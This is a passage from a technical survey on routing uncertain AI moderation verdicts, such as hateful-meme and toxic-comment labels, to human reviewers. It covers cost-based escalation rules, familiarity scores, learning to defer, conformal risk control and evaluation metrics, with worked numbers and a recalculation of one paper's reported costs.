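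So token probability carries information about errors on memes. But these results concern the posts the model is most confident about, while a platform that can review 5% of posts needs a good ranking among those the model is least confident about. The study also doesn't compare token probability with agreement or a self-check.

An operator could make that comparison with a moderate amount of computation. The model would give one direct verdict on each of the 10,000 daily posts, then ten reasoned verdicts on each of the 2,000 with the lowest token probability, which takes 30,000 calls in total. Labeling a sample of those 2,000 posts would show whether agreement among the ten verdicts finds errors that token probability ranks too low. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* uses a similar method, in which three different models label each meme and people review the memes on which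 the models don't agree well enough.

Policy is a harder problem because whether a meme breaks the rules depends on the platform, while most questions about photos have the same answer whoever asks. Suppose a platform allows mockery of a religion but bans attacks on its followers. A model that treats both as hate may label a joke about a ritual "hateful" in ten out of ten samples, with a token probability of 0.99. The platform's reviewers would overturn that verdict despite the model's high confidence scores. Putting the policy in the prompt may help, but the scores still can't show whether the model has applied it correctly.

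A separate scorer can learn this from reviewers' past decisions. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains such a scorer for moderation by combining several signals from the model. SIEVES would need a different kind of evidence, because a crop of the skunk fits both an innocent reading and an insulting one. The answering model could instead name the group under attack and the rule the meme breaks, and the scorer could check both against the post. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest extending their method to other kinds of evidence, but they tested it only with image crops.

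## Choosing what to escalate

The scores in the previous sections rank posts by how likely the model is to be wrong. To decide which posts to send to review, an operator has to compare the cost of a review with what it saves.

### The cost rule

Suppose an error costs $c_e$, a review costs $c_r$, and reviewers are always right. If the model has a probability $p$ of being wrong about a post, an automatic decision has an expected cost of $p\,c_e$. Review is cheaper when

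$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the system should escalate every post whose calibrated confidence is below 0.9. This is Chow's rule from the first section, counting a review as 0.1 of an error.

If there are two labels and both kinds of error cost the same, $p$ should never exceed 0.5, because the system could switch to the other label. So no post is worth reviewing if a review costs more than half as much as an error.

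### When the two errors cost different amounts

Leaving a hateful post up usually does more damage than removing a harmless one. Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to the first error, 2 to the second, and 1 to a review. If a post has a calibrated probability $q$ of being hateful, leaving it up has an expected loss of $10q$ and removing it has an expected loss of $2(1-q)$.

| Probability of hate | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest |
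|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Leave up |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.76 | 1 | Review |
| 0.40 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | Review |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | Remove |

Leaving a post up has a lower expected loss than review when $10q < 1$, and removing it does when $2(1-q) < 1$. The system should therefore leave a post up when $q$ is below 0.1, remove it when $q$ is above 0.5, and escalate it when $q$ is in between.

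These decisions differ from those of a confidence threshold. In the first section, the skunk meme went to a reviewer because its probability of being hateful, and therefore the model's confidence, was only 0.60. Under these costs, the system removes it without review. A post with a 0.12 probability of being hateful now goes to a reviewer despite a confidence of 0.88. An operator who is uncomfortable removing posts that have a 40% chance of being harmless has set the cost of wrongful removal too low.

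Review saves the most when leaving a post up and removing it have the same expected cost. Here, that happens at a probability of 1/6, where both cost 1.67, so no post is worth reviewing if a review costs more than that. In general, if the two errors cost $a$ and $b$, the limit is $ab/(a+b)$.

The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the share of live posts that are hateful. In the section on calibration, correcting for this share lowered one post's probability of being hateful from 0.90 to 0.16. Without the correction, the system would remove that post, even though its corrected probability is close to the point where review is most valuable.

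### A fixed threshold or a fixed number of places

The cost rule can select more posts than the reviewers can check. If an error costs 10 times as much as a review, the platform should escalate every post with a confidence below 0.9. In the reliability table for the running example, that is a fifth of posts, or 2,000 a day, but the reviewers can check only 500.

A threshold of 0.70 fits the capacity on an average day, because 5% of posts in that table score below it. But the number of posts varies from day to day. The alternative is to send the 500 posts with the lowest confidence scores to review each day. The table below assumes that the mix of posts stays the same.

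| Posts that day | Threshold of 0.70: posts sent | Errors among them | 500 places: lowest confidence accepted automatically | Errors among the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 105 | 0.80 | 180 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 210 | 0.70 | 210 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 420 | just above 0.60 | 220 |

On the quiet day, the fixed threshold leaves half of the reviewers' time unused and misses 75 errors they could have caught. On the busy day, it sends them twice as many posts as they can judge, so 500 posts wait.

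Sending a fixed number of posts to review each day avoids both problems, but the posts with the day's lowest confidence scores can't be identified until the day ends. The system can reset the cutoff every hour using scores from the past 24 hours, or it can rank waiting posts by risk and give the top one to each reviewer who becomes free. When errors have unequal losses, posts should be ranked by the expected loss of the best automatic decision, which is the smaller of $10q$ and $2(1-q)$, instead of by confidence.

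The cost rule can then help decide how many reviewers to hire. On an average day, 1,500 posts score between 0.70 and 0.90, and the model is wrong about 350 of them. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, reviewing all 1,500 posts would cost 1,500 and save 3,500.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise fixed thresholds because they don't adjust to workload. They cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is 4 million posts per reviewer. Their rule multiplies the expected hourly loss from the best automatic decision by the number of hours people will keep viewing the post, and then by a weight. The post joins the review queue only if the number of similar posts already waiting is below the result. For example, if the expected loss is 0.2 an hour for 30 hours and the weight is 1, fewer than six similar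 posts must be waiting.

The rule also handles posts that vary in severity. Suppose half the posts of one type do harm of 1 and half have a value of 1, so leaving them all up causes an average harm of 0.5 per post. In another type, 10% do harm of 20 and the rest have a value of 5. The system should clearly leave the second type up, but that causes an average harm of 2 per post. The second type should therefore have priority for review, even though the first type is the borderline one.

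Lykouris and Weng found in simulations that the rule did substantially better than rules that don't account for the queue. They assume that reviewers see how harmful every post truly is.

### Joining an error score with a familiarity score

The ImageNet experiment in the section on distance scores used one threshold for confidence and another for familiarity. However, two thresholds ignore how the risks add up. Let $r$ be the probability of error if the post is familiar, $u$ the probability that it is unfamiliar, and $e$ the model's error rate on unfamiliar posts. The total probability of error is

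$$p = (1-u)\,r + u\,e.$$

Suppose $e$ is 40%, as in the running example, and the thresholds are 0.10 for $r$ and 0.20 for $u$. A post with $r$ = 0.09 and $u$ = 0.19 passes both thresholds even though its probability of error is 15%, while a post with $r$ = 0.11 and $u$ = 0 fails with a probability of only 11%.

A weighted sum avoids this mistake. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) adds up the expected costs of accepting and rejecting an input, with separate costs for familiar and unfamiliar ones. If an error costs 1 and every review costs $c$, the resulting rule is to escalate when

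$$r + (e - c)\,\frac{u}{1-u} > c.$$

With $r$ = 0.04, $u$ = 0.20, $e$ = 0.40 and $c$ = 0.10, the left side is 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.115, so the post goes to review. If $e$, the model's error rate on unfamiliar posts, were 0.10 instead of 0.40, the weight on familiarity would be zero.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that a weighted sum of this kind is the best selector for a related goal. The goal is to minimise a mix of the error rate on accepted familiar inputs and the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, while accepting at least a set share of familiar inputs. As in the ImageNet experiment, they count every accepted unfamiliar input as a mistake, which is too strict for new meme formats.

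Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, turn a similar rule into a practical method. It is called a plug-in estimator because the developer derives the best rule for known probabilities and then plugs in estimates of them. Let $s$ be the model's confidence and $f$ the density of familiar data at the input divided by the density of unfamiliar data. The system escalates when

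$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})(1 - s) + \frac{c_{out}}{f} > c_{in},$$

where $c_{in}$ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input and $c_{out}$ the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one. The rule is a confidence threshold that rises as the input becomes less familiar. With $c_{in}$ = 0.1 and $c_{out}$ = 0.2, the minimum confidence is 0.89 when $f$ is 10 and 0.93 when $f$ is 4. When $f$ is 1, the system escalates the input whatever its confidence.

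The difficulty is estimating $f$. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced it with existing familiarity scores and tested the result on image classifiers, using a test set in which half the images were unfamiliar. They measured the combined penalty for errors and accepted unfamiliar images, averaged over all levels of abstention.

- With ImageNet as the familiar data, a "residual" score, which measures how far an embedding departs from the main directions of the training data, beat confidence alone on five of eight unfamiliar collections. On photos of celebrities, the cost fell from 0.241 to 0.145. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, it rose from 0.325 to 0.378.
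- A score based on the size of the embedding was worse than confidence alone on all eight collections. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the same score beat confidence on every collection.
- SIRC, an older formula that multiplies the two scores, improved on confidence for seven of the eight ImageNet collections when it used the residual score. Its gains were smaller on the five where the plug-in estimator helped, but its only loss was 0.002.

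A formula that is optimal for perfect estimates can therefore do more damage than a cruder one when the estimates are poor.

### Estimating familiarity from live posts

Franc and colleagues also prove that no method can learn the best selector from familiar data alone without assumptions about the unfamiliar data. The training posts don't determine what new posts will be like, and a selector that suits one kind may fail on another.

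An operator can use unlabeled live posts to estimate the probability that a post is unfamiliar, which the class probabilities in the first section could not provide. The operator trains a second classifier to tell training posts from live ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a post a 75% probability of being live, posts like it are three times as common in the live stream as in the training data. If 90% of live posts are familiar, familiar posts account for only 0.9 of that 3, so the probability that the post is unfamiliar is 1 − 0.9/3 = 70%.

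Methods by Franc and colleagues and by Narasimhan and colleagues both build on this idea. In Narasimhan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, the version trained on mixed data beat all the others on five of seven collections when the unfamiliar images came from the same source in training and testing. When the sources differed, it came first in only three of ten tests. A sample of live posts therefore helps mainly with the kinds of unfamiliar posts it already contains.

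Another approach, from *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025), is to compare an input's distance to training examples the model got right with its distance to those it got wrong. This approximates the density of correctly classified inputs at a point divided by the density of misclassified ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, implies that this ratio is the best score. A post in a new format can then score well if it lies near a region where the model is usually right.

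Heng and Soh also add these distances to scores based on logits. The sum is exactly right if each score is the logarithm of a density ratio and the two contain independent information. They focus on inputs that change while the classes stay the same, as happens when new meme formats appear, and report better results than existing scores on image and text tasks, including with CLIP. A developer needs enough examples of the model's mistakes to measure distances from. A model that is right on 92% of posts makes about 400 errors on 5,000 held-out posts, but few of those errors will be in formats that are new today.

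### Training a model to predict errors

Choosing weights by hand becomes impractical with more than two scores, so a developer can instead train a small model to predict whether the main model is right. With only two scores, a formula can be enough. Zhang and Carlone use the ambiguity of the embeddings as a first estimate of uncertainty, then update it with the spread of the sampled answers using Bayes' rule. Such a formula gives more weight to the more precise score. For example, if the first estimate is 0.3 with a variance of 0.04 and the answers give 0.7 with a variance of 0.01, the result is 0.62.

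The most relevant test for moderation is *LLM Performance Predictors*, which Bachar, Levi and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. Most of them work at Zefr, a company that checks content for advertisers. They used 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with text, thumbnails, transcripts and frames. The policies covered death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content for children. They also used 1,680 English texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset.

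Nine general-purpose models classified the videos. Each answer was a single digit that stood for no, yes, inconclusive evidence or inconclusive definition. When a model answered "inconclusive", the researchers asked again and allowed only yes or no, so they could mark the answer right or wrong.

They collected three groups of features from each answer:

- token probabilities, including the largest probability, the margin between the top two and the entropy of the top five
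- the confidence that the model stated, as a number and as one of five bands
- whether the model had called the evidence or the definition inconclusive.

They left out features of the model's reasoning because step-by-step reasoning raised its confidence and made calibration worse.

Ridge regression then combines the features. With $f_i$ for the features of answer $i$ and $z_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, it finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

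$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(z_i - (w^\top f_i + b)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the result stable when there are overlapping features, such as entropy and the largest probability. Platt scaling or isotonic regression turns the output into a probability. For videos, the researchers trained on about 800 examples and tested on about 300, 45 of which were errors.

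On the English texts, the regression ranked errors better than any single score for all seven models tested. On the videos, AUROC rose for three models, including GPT-4o mini (from 0.84 to 0.89). It fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and by less than 0.01 for the other five. With only 45 errors, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05 to 0.07, although comparing scores on the same videos removes some of that noise.

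### A double count in the reported costs

The paper also reports large cost savings, but its cost formula has a mistake. Let $M$ be the number of missed errors, $K$ the number of caught errors and $N$ the number of needless reviews. The formula is

$$C = c_e M + (c_r - c_e)K + c_r N.$$

The researchers estimate that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when errors drive customers away. If a missed error costs 1, a caught error should cost 0.64, the price of the review, but the formula gives −0.36. Catching an error therefore appears to save 1.36 instead of 0.36, because the formula counts the avoided error twice, once by leaving it out of $M$ and once as a credit.

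The plain cost is $c_e M + c_r(K+N)$, which can be calculated from the paper's figures. Never escalating costs \$42 on the videos, so each of the 45 errors costs about \$0.93, and each review costs about \$0.60. For GPT-4o mini, the regression escalated 80 videos at a reported cost of \$22. Without any savings, the errors would cost \$42 and the reviews \$48, for a total of \$90. The reported cost subtracts the savings twice, so the plain cost is halfway between \$22 and \$90, at \$56, which is more than the \$42 for never escalating.

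The table uses the same calculation for all nine models. Its plain costs are approximate because the paper's figures are rounded. The single scores are the largest probability, the margin and the entropy.

| Model | AUROC, best single score | AUROC, regression | Videos escalated by regression | Reported cost, regression | Plain cost, regression | Plain cost, cheapest single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
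| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | 80 | \$22 | \$56 | \$72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.84 | 38 | \$29 | \$47 | \$63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.84 | 40 | \$30 | \$48 | \$63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.68 | 20 | \$40 | \$47 | \$74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.67 | 0.69 | 64 | \$45 | \$63 | \$110 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.63 | 0.66 | 15 | \$34 | \$43 | \$41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 65 | \$36 | \$59 | \$44 |
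| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 46 | \$47 | \$58 | \$55 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 78 | \$39 | \$64 | \$49 |

The ranking of methods holds only in part. The regression has the lowest cost, or ties for it, for eight of the nine models by the reported costs, but has the lowest for only five by plain costs. The cost of never escalating is no higher than the regression's for all nine, though the difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash is within rounding. On the English texts, the regression has the lowest cost of the four scores for six of seven models, but again its cost is never lower than that of always trusting the model.

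The last three rows deserve less weight. For these models, the paper lists identical costs and escalation counts for the regression and the margin, which may be a copying error.

The recalculation also can't show each method's cost at its best threshold. The double count halves the error probability at which review appears worthwhile, from 0.64 to 0.32, so the researchers chose thresholds that escalate too much. But even a better threshold would not have made review worthwhile when each review counts as 0.64 errors, because the videos have only two possible labels and both kinds of error count equally. If a verdict is 70% likely to be wrong according to the regression, reversing it results in 0.30 expected errors, which is less than the 0.64 for a review.

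For GPT-4o mini, the figures imply that the regression caught about 36 of the 45 errors with 80 reviews, while the margin caught about 37 with 107. The regression therefore raised the share of reviews that caught an error from 34% to 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the regression's advantage came mainly from escalating less. It caught about 7 errors with 20 reviews, while the margin caught about 24 with 90. If one error counted as much as ten reviews, the margin would be the better choice for this model.

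*LLM Performance Predictors* states that its conclusions hold for cost ratios from 0.4 to 0.9, but the supporting table covers only the regression, and its values don't fit the cost formula. With a fixed threshold, cost should rise linearly with the ratio, but the extended version of the paper lists costs of 72, 22 and 96 for GPT-4o mini on video at ratios of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9.

### Learning to defer

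All of these rules treat reviewers as equally good at every post. Learning to defer instead trains the system on reviewers' actual decisions. Mozannar and Sontag show that, if reviews are free, the system with the fewest errors defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Such a system can keep a post with a confidence of 0.75, because reviewers are right about similar posts only 70% of the time, yet send a post with a confidence of 0.90 to review, because reviewers are right about posts like that one 95% of the time.

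Their method adds a "defer" output to the classifier. For a training post with correct label $y$ and reviewer's decision $m$, the loss is

$$-\log P(y) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log P(\text{defer}).$$

The second term rewards deferring only on posts that the reviewer got right. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the ideal outputs for the post with a confidence of 0.90 are 0.90/1.95 = 0.46 for the predicted label, 0.05 for the other label and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers.

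A threshold requires only a score, plus labels for calibration if it is set according to the consequences of each decision. Learning to defer also requires reviewers' decisions on training posts and separately obtained correct labels to identify the reviewers' errors. If only some posts have reviewers' decisions, a developer can train a model on those posts to predict where reviewers err and use it to fill in the missing decisions. On small photos, Mozannar and Sontag found that learning to defer this way gave 96.3% accuracy for the whole system, compared with 95.1% for training separate models of the classifier's and the reviewer's confidence.

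*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) objects that learning to defer ignores limits on human capacity and would send every post to the better decision-maker. Ranking can partly solve this. In a test on chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag sorted cases by how far the "defer" output exceeded the best class output and deferred only as many as they wanted. This sets the share of cases sent to humans but doesn't account for a queue of cases waiting for review.

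The gain in text moderation was small. Mozannar and Sontag tested the system on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, with a simulated reviewer who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English. The system was 92.9% accurate, against 92.4% for a method that compared separate confidence estimates, and the margins of error overlap. The advantage was larger when training data was scarce, with 70% accuracy against 62% after training on 2,000 photos.

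Combining a classifier with a fair reviewer can also make the system less fair. In another version of the tweet experiment, the simulated reviewer was equally accurate on both groups. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. When the system deferred by comparing confidences, the gap grew to 45 points. An operator should therefore check false alarms for each group after deferral as well as before.

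### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guarantee. Villate-Castillo and colleagues use the basic version, conformal prediction, to detect toxic comments. It gives each comment a set of possible labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains both "toxic" and "non-toxic", the comment goes to a moderator.

This method is useful only if the chosen probability exceeds the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 92% of posts and the operator chooses 90%. With the simplest conformal score, a label enters the set only if its probability is above 0.5, so no set contains both labels and no post goes to review.

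Conformal risk control applies the same idea to other losses, provided that they can't increase as the system escalates more. A suitable loss for deferral is 1 if the system decides a post automatically and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$ and takes $n$ labelled posts that played no part in training. The threshold is the lowest one at which

$$\frac{\text{automatic errors} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

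If the next post comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its probability of being an automatic error is then at most $\alpha$, because it is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ posts. Its label is unknown, so the formula uses the worst case and counts it as an error.

With 2,000 labelled posts and a limit of 4%, the system may make at most 79 automatic errors. A model that is right on 92% of posts makes 160 errors, so at least 81 of them must go to review. The guarantee on errors does not limit the number of posts escalated, and with the error rates in the reliability table, catching those 81 errors requires escalating about 12% of posts, more than twice the platform's review capacity.

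The guarantee is also an average over all posts and possible calibration sets, so it doesn't hold separately for each target group or meme format. It limits automatic errors as a share of all posts, so with 88% coverage, the selective risk could be 4.5%.

New content breaks the assumption that the next post is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Suppose a tenth of posts arrive in new formats, and the model is right on 60% of them but as confident as it is on familiar posts. The system still decides 88% of the new-format posts automatically, so 35% of all new-format posts become automatic errors. This raises automatic errors to about 7% of all posts, above the operator's 4% limit.

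A larger calibration set drawn from old posts would not help, because the estimate for those posts was already accurate. If the mix of known formats changes, the operator can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration posts in the formats that have become more common, but this does not work for a format that has no posts in the calibration set.

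## Measuring whether deferral works

An operator choosing between several scores and escalation rules needs to know which leaves the fewest errors. The metrics below compare scores on labelled test posts. The model's accuracy doesn't show which score is better, because changing the score usually doesn't change the model's predictions.

### The risk-coverage curve

The evaluator sorts the test posts from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. After $k$ of $n$ posts, coverage is $k/n$ and the selective risk is $R_k$. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk:

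$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k, \qquad R_k = \frac{\text{errors among the first } k}{k}.$$

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the same errors by all $n$ posts instead. This gives the generalised risk $G_k$, the chance that a post is both accepted and wrong. The average of $G_k$ is the AUGRC.

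Suppose a model gets three of ten posts wrong. The table shows both risks for two scores, one that ranks the errors 5th, 9th and 10th and one that ranks them 8th, 9th and 10th.

| Posts accepted | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at 5, 9, 10: selective risk | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.116 |
| Errors at 5, 9, 10: generalised risk | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
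| Errors at 8, 9, 10: selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| Errors at 8, 9, 10: generalised risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The second score ranks the errors perfectly, but neither of its averages is zero because the model still makes three errors.

AURC gives very confident errors a lot of weight, so the worse of two systems can get the better (lower) score. Among ten posts ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank 1 adds 0.29 to AURC and an error at rank 10 adds 0.01. For AUGRC, the figures are 0.10 and 0.01. A model with errors at ranks 1 and 10 has an AURC of 0.30, while one with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 has an AURC of 0.26, although it makes more errors and separates them less well from correct predictions. Their AUGRC scores, 0.11 and 0.18, put them in the right order.

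Traub and colleagues found the same reversal between two methods on CIFAR-10. A few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled photos caused it. Meme labels are often disputed, so AURC is risky for memes too. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

Papers also compute AURC differently. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses the sum above. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the grid, which would change 0.116 to 0.112 and 0.065 to 0.055.

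### Metrics for ranking alone

The AUROC for errors is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The ten posts form 21 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. With errors at ranks 5, 9 and 10, the error at rank 5 has higher confidence than three correct predictions, so the AUROC is 18/21 = 0.86. With errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10, it is 1.

AUGRC combines this ranking with accuracy. If $A$ is the AUROC for errors and $a$ the accuracy, Traub and colleagues show that

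$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The second term remains even when the ranking is perfect. The formula gives 0.075 for the first score. The sum over ten posts gives 0.09 because it includes an extra $(1-a)/2n$, which becomes negligible on a large test set.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares a confidence score's ranking of posts with random and perfect rankings. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes a version in which the posts with the lowest confidence go first to a reviewer who is always right. A curve shows the remaining errors, as a share of all posts, as more posts are reviewed. With random ranking, this share falls in a straight line to zero. PRR is the area between that line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the line and the perfect ranking's curve. A negative PRR means the score ranks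 posts worse than random.

This is the generalised-risk curve read from right to left. When predictions are either right or wrong, the ratio therefore equals $2A - 1$. The ratio is 0.71 for the first score.

Other papers calculate PRR differently. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) leaves out rejected answers, averages the quality of the rest, and stops after rejecting half, since rejecting more is rarely practical. For the same ten posts, this gives about 0.56, or 0.78 without stopping at half. Welch and colleagues probably also left out rejected answers, because they report a PRR of 0.71 for one model on pet photos, while its accuracy of 79.3% and AUGRC of 0.056 give about 0.58 by the formula above. PRRs from different papers can't be compared unless both papers state which version they use.

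### System accuracy

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random. A platform that can review 5% of posts always operates near 95% coverage, so it also needs a metric for that coverage level.

Kivlichan and colleagues measure the accuracy of the model and reviewers together. Assume that reviewers are always right. The final decision on a post is then right in two cases that can't overlap: the model was right, or it was wrong and a reviewer saw the post. Adding their probabilities gives

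$$\text{system accuracy} = P(\text{right}) + P(\text{reviewed})\,P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reviewed}).$$

The last factor is review efficiency, so system accuracy equals model accuracy plus review capacity times review efficiency.

In the running example, a review efficiency of 40% means that reviewers correct 200 errors among the 500 posts they review, so system accuracy is 92% + 5% × 40% = 94%. Accuracy would be 92.4% if the posts were selected at random and 97% if selection were perfect.

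At 40% efficiency, 600 errors remain. They make up 6% of all posts (the generalised risk at 95% coverage) and 6.3% of the 9,500 automatic decisions (the selective risk). Kivlichan and colleagues also define review effectiveness, the share of the model's errors that review catches, which here is 200 out of 800, or 25%.

At this capacity, one extra point of model accuracy raises system accuracy as much as 20 extra points of review efficiency. A model that is right on 93% of posts, with a review efficiency of 25%, gives a system accuracy of 94.25%, which is higher than the 94% above.

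Unlike studies that count escalated cases as correct, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) assigns them to a separate review pathway and doesn't count them as diagnosed, so its results can't be read as system accuracy.

### Which metrics mix accuracy with ranking

| Metric | Better when | Does model accuracy affect it? |
|---|---|---|
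| AUROC for errors | Higher | No |
| PRR with rejected posts counted as right | Higher | No |
| PRR on retained posts only | Higher | Somewhat |
| Excess AURC (AURC minus its value for perfect ranking) | Lower | Somewhat |
| AURC, AUGRC, selective risk | Lower | Yes |
| System accuracy | Higher | Yes |
| Review efficiency | Higher | Yes, and it often falls when the model improves |
| Brier score, negative log-likelihood | Lower | Yes, and so does calibration |

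Review efficiency falls as the model improves because there are fewer errors to find. For instance, random selection has an efficiency of 8% when the model is wrong on 8% of posts and 4% when it is wrong on 4%.

Experiments by Welch and colleagues show why it helps to report a ranking metric alongside one that also reflects accuracy. On maths problems with figures, they compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason, using the entropy of the answer's tokens as the uncertainty score. The reasoning version had a better AUGRC (0.108 against 0.146) but a worse PRR (−0.06 against 0.41). Its AUGRC was better because accuracy had risen from 64% to 80%, even though the score was useless for ranking its answers. At 80% accuracy, random scores would have given a slightly better AUGRC, about 0.099.

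### The 2021 moderation benchmark

Kivlichan and colleagues used these metrics in a large test of deferral in moderation. The study covers only text and uses BERT, so it is mainly of historical interest. They trained and tested models on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, then applied them to comments from around 50 news sites. They report one million news comments in the text, but their class counts add up to 1,999,514.

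They compared five methods:

- a plain BERT model
- Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes
- an ensemble of ten models
- SNGP, which modifies the network so that confidence reflects distance from the training data
- an ensemble of SNGP models.

The researchers tested each method at eight review capacities, from 0.1% to 20%, and with two ways of choosing comments for review. They sent either the comments with the highest toxicity scores, which is a common practice, or those with probabilities closest to 0.5.

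Choosing comments for review by uncertainty rather than toxicity gave a higher system AUROC throughout. System AUROC is the ordinary AUROC for separating toxic from harmless comments, calculated as if reviewers correct every comment they receive. On Wikipedia comments, switching from toxicity to uncertainty improved system AUROC more than any change of model did. Kivlichan and colleagues report that the switch raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points.

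The advantage of choosing comments by uncertainty was less consistent for accuracy. With ordinary training, choosing by toxicity gave higher review efficiency on news comments at a capacity of about 2%. At 5%, the best system accuracy came from an SNGP ensemble that sent the most toxic comments for review. On Wikipedia comments, choosing by toxicity gave higher system accuracy above a capacity of 10%. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute the crossover in efficiency to false alarms, which reviewers catch when they check the comments the model flags. For a given model and capacity, the identity means that higher efficiency always gives higher system accuracy. Their statement that higher efficiency doesn't directly improve the overall system is true only of system AUROC.

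The ensembles had the best system AUROC. Monte Carlo dropout sometimes had the best review efficiency but never the best system AUROC, because its predictions were weaker. The differences between methods were small. With ordinary training on Wikipedia comments, the AUROC for errors was 0.923 for one BERT model, 0.925 for an ensemble of ten and 0.928 for dropout.

Kivlichan and colleagues also tried focal loss, which gives easy training examples less weight. It raised the plain model's accuracy on Wikipedia comments from 92.3% to 94.8% but lowered the area under its precision-recall curve for errors from 0.41 to 0.38. They describe this drop as a loss of quality in the uncertainty scores. However, even random scores do worse on that metric when there are fewer errors, and the AUROC for errors rose from 0.923 to 0.941, so the scores probably became better at ranking errors above correct predictions.

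### Metrics for unfamiliar inputs

For out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar post as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of unfamiliar posts that the detector accepts as familiar when it correctly accepts 95% of familiar ones.

Suppose 1,000 of the platform's 10,000 posts are in new formats and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It would flag 600 new-format posts and 450 familiar ones, together more than twice what the reviewers can handle.

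Neither metric measures errors. In the running example with new formats, a perfect detector of those formats would have an OOD AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for detecting errors would be only 0.64, because it would flag 36% of the errors (400 of 1,120) and 7% of the correct predictions.

Guérin and colleagues compared six scores on image classifiers and found that how well the scores detected out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs did not show which was best at finding errors. The same problem appears with CLIP. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports that the largest class probability beat three popular OOD scores (the largest logit, energy and maximum concept matching) at detecting wrong predictions.

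AUROC and FPR95 can cause confusion because researchers use them both to measure how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs and to measure how well it separates right from wrong predictions. *ViLU* (2025) uses them for right and wrong predictions, with CLIP on photos. Researchers should state which two groups they are comparing.

### Other ways an evaluation can mislead

Testing only on familiar data doesn't show how well a model handles new content. In the benchmark by Kivlichan and colleagues, plain BERT's AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia comments to 0.78 on news comments. Its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, but only because 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, compared with 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments. A model that passed every news comment would have been 97.5% accurate.

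Testing only on familiar data can also hide a score's value. Gogulapati tested an image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos and found that adding a distance score to confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.92 to 0.88. But the test included none of the unfamiliar images that a distance score is meant to detect, and it used a single training run.

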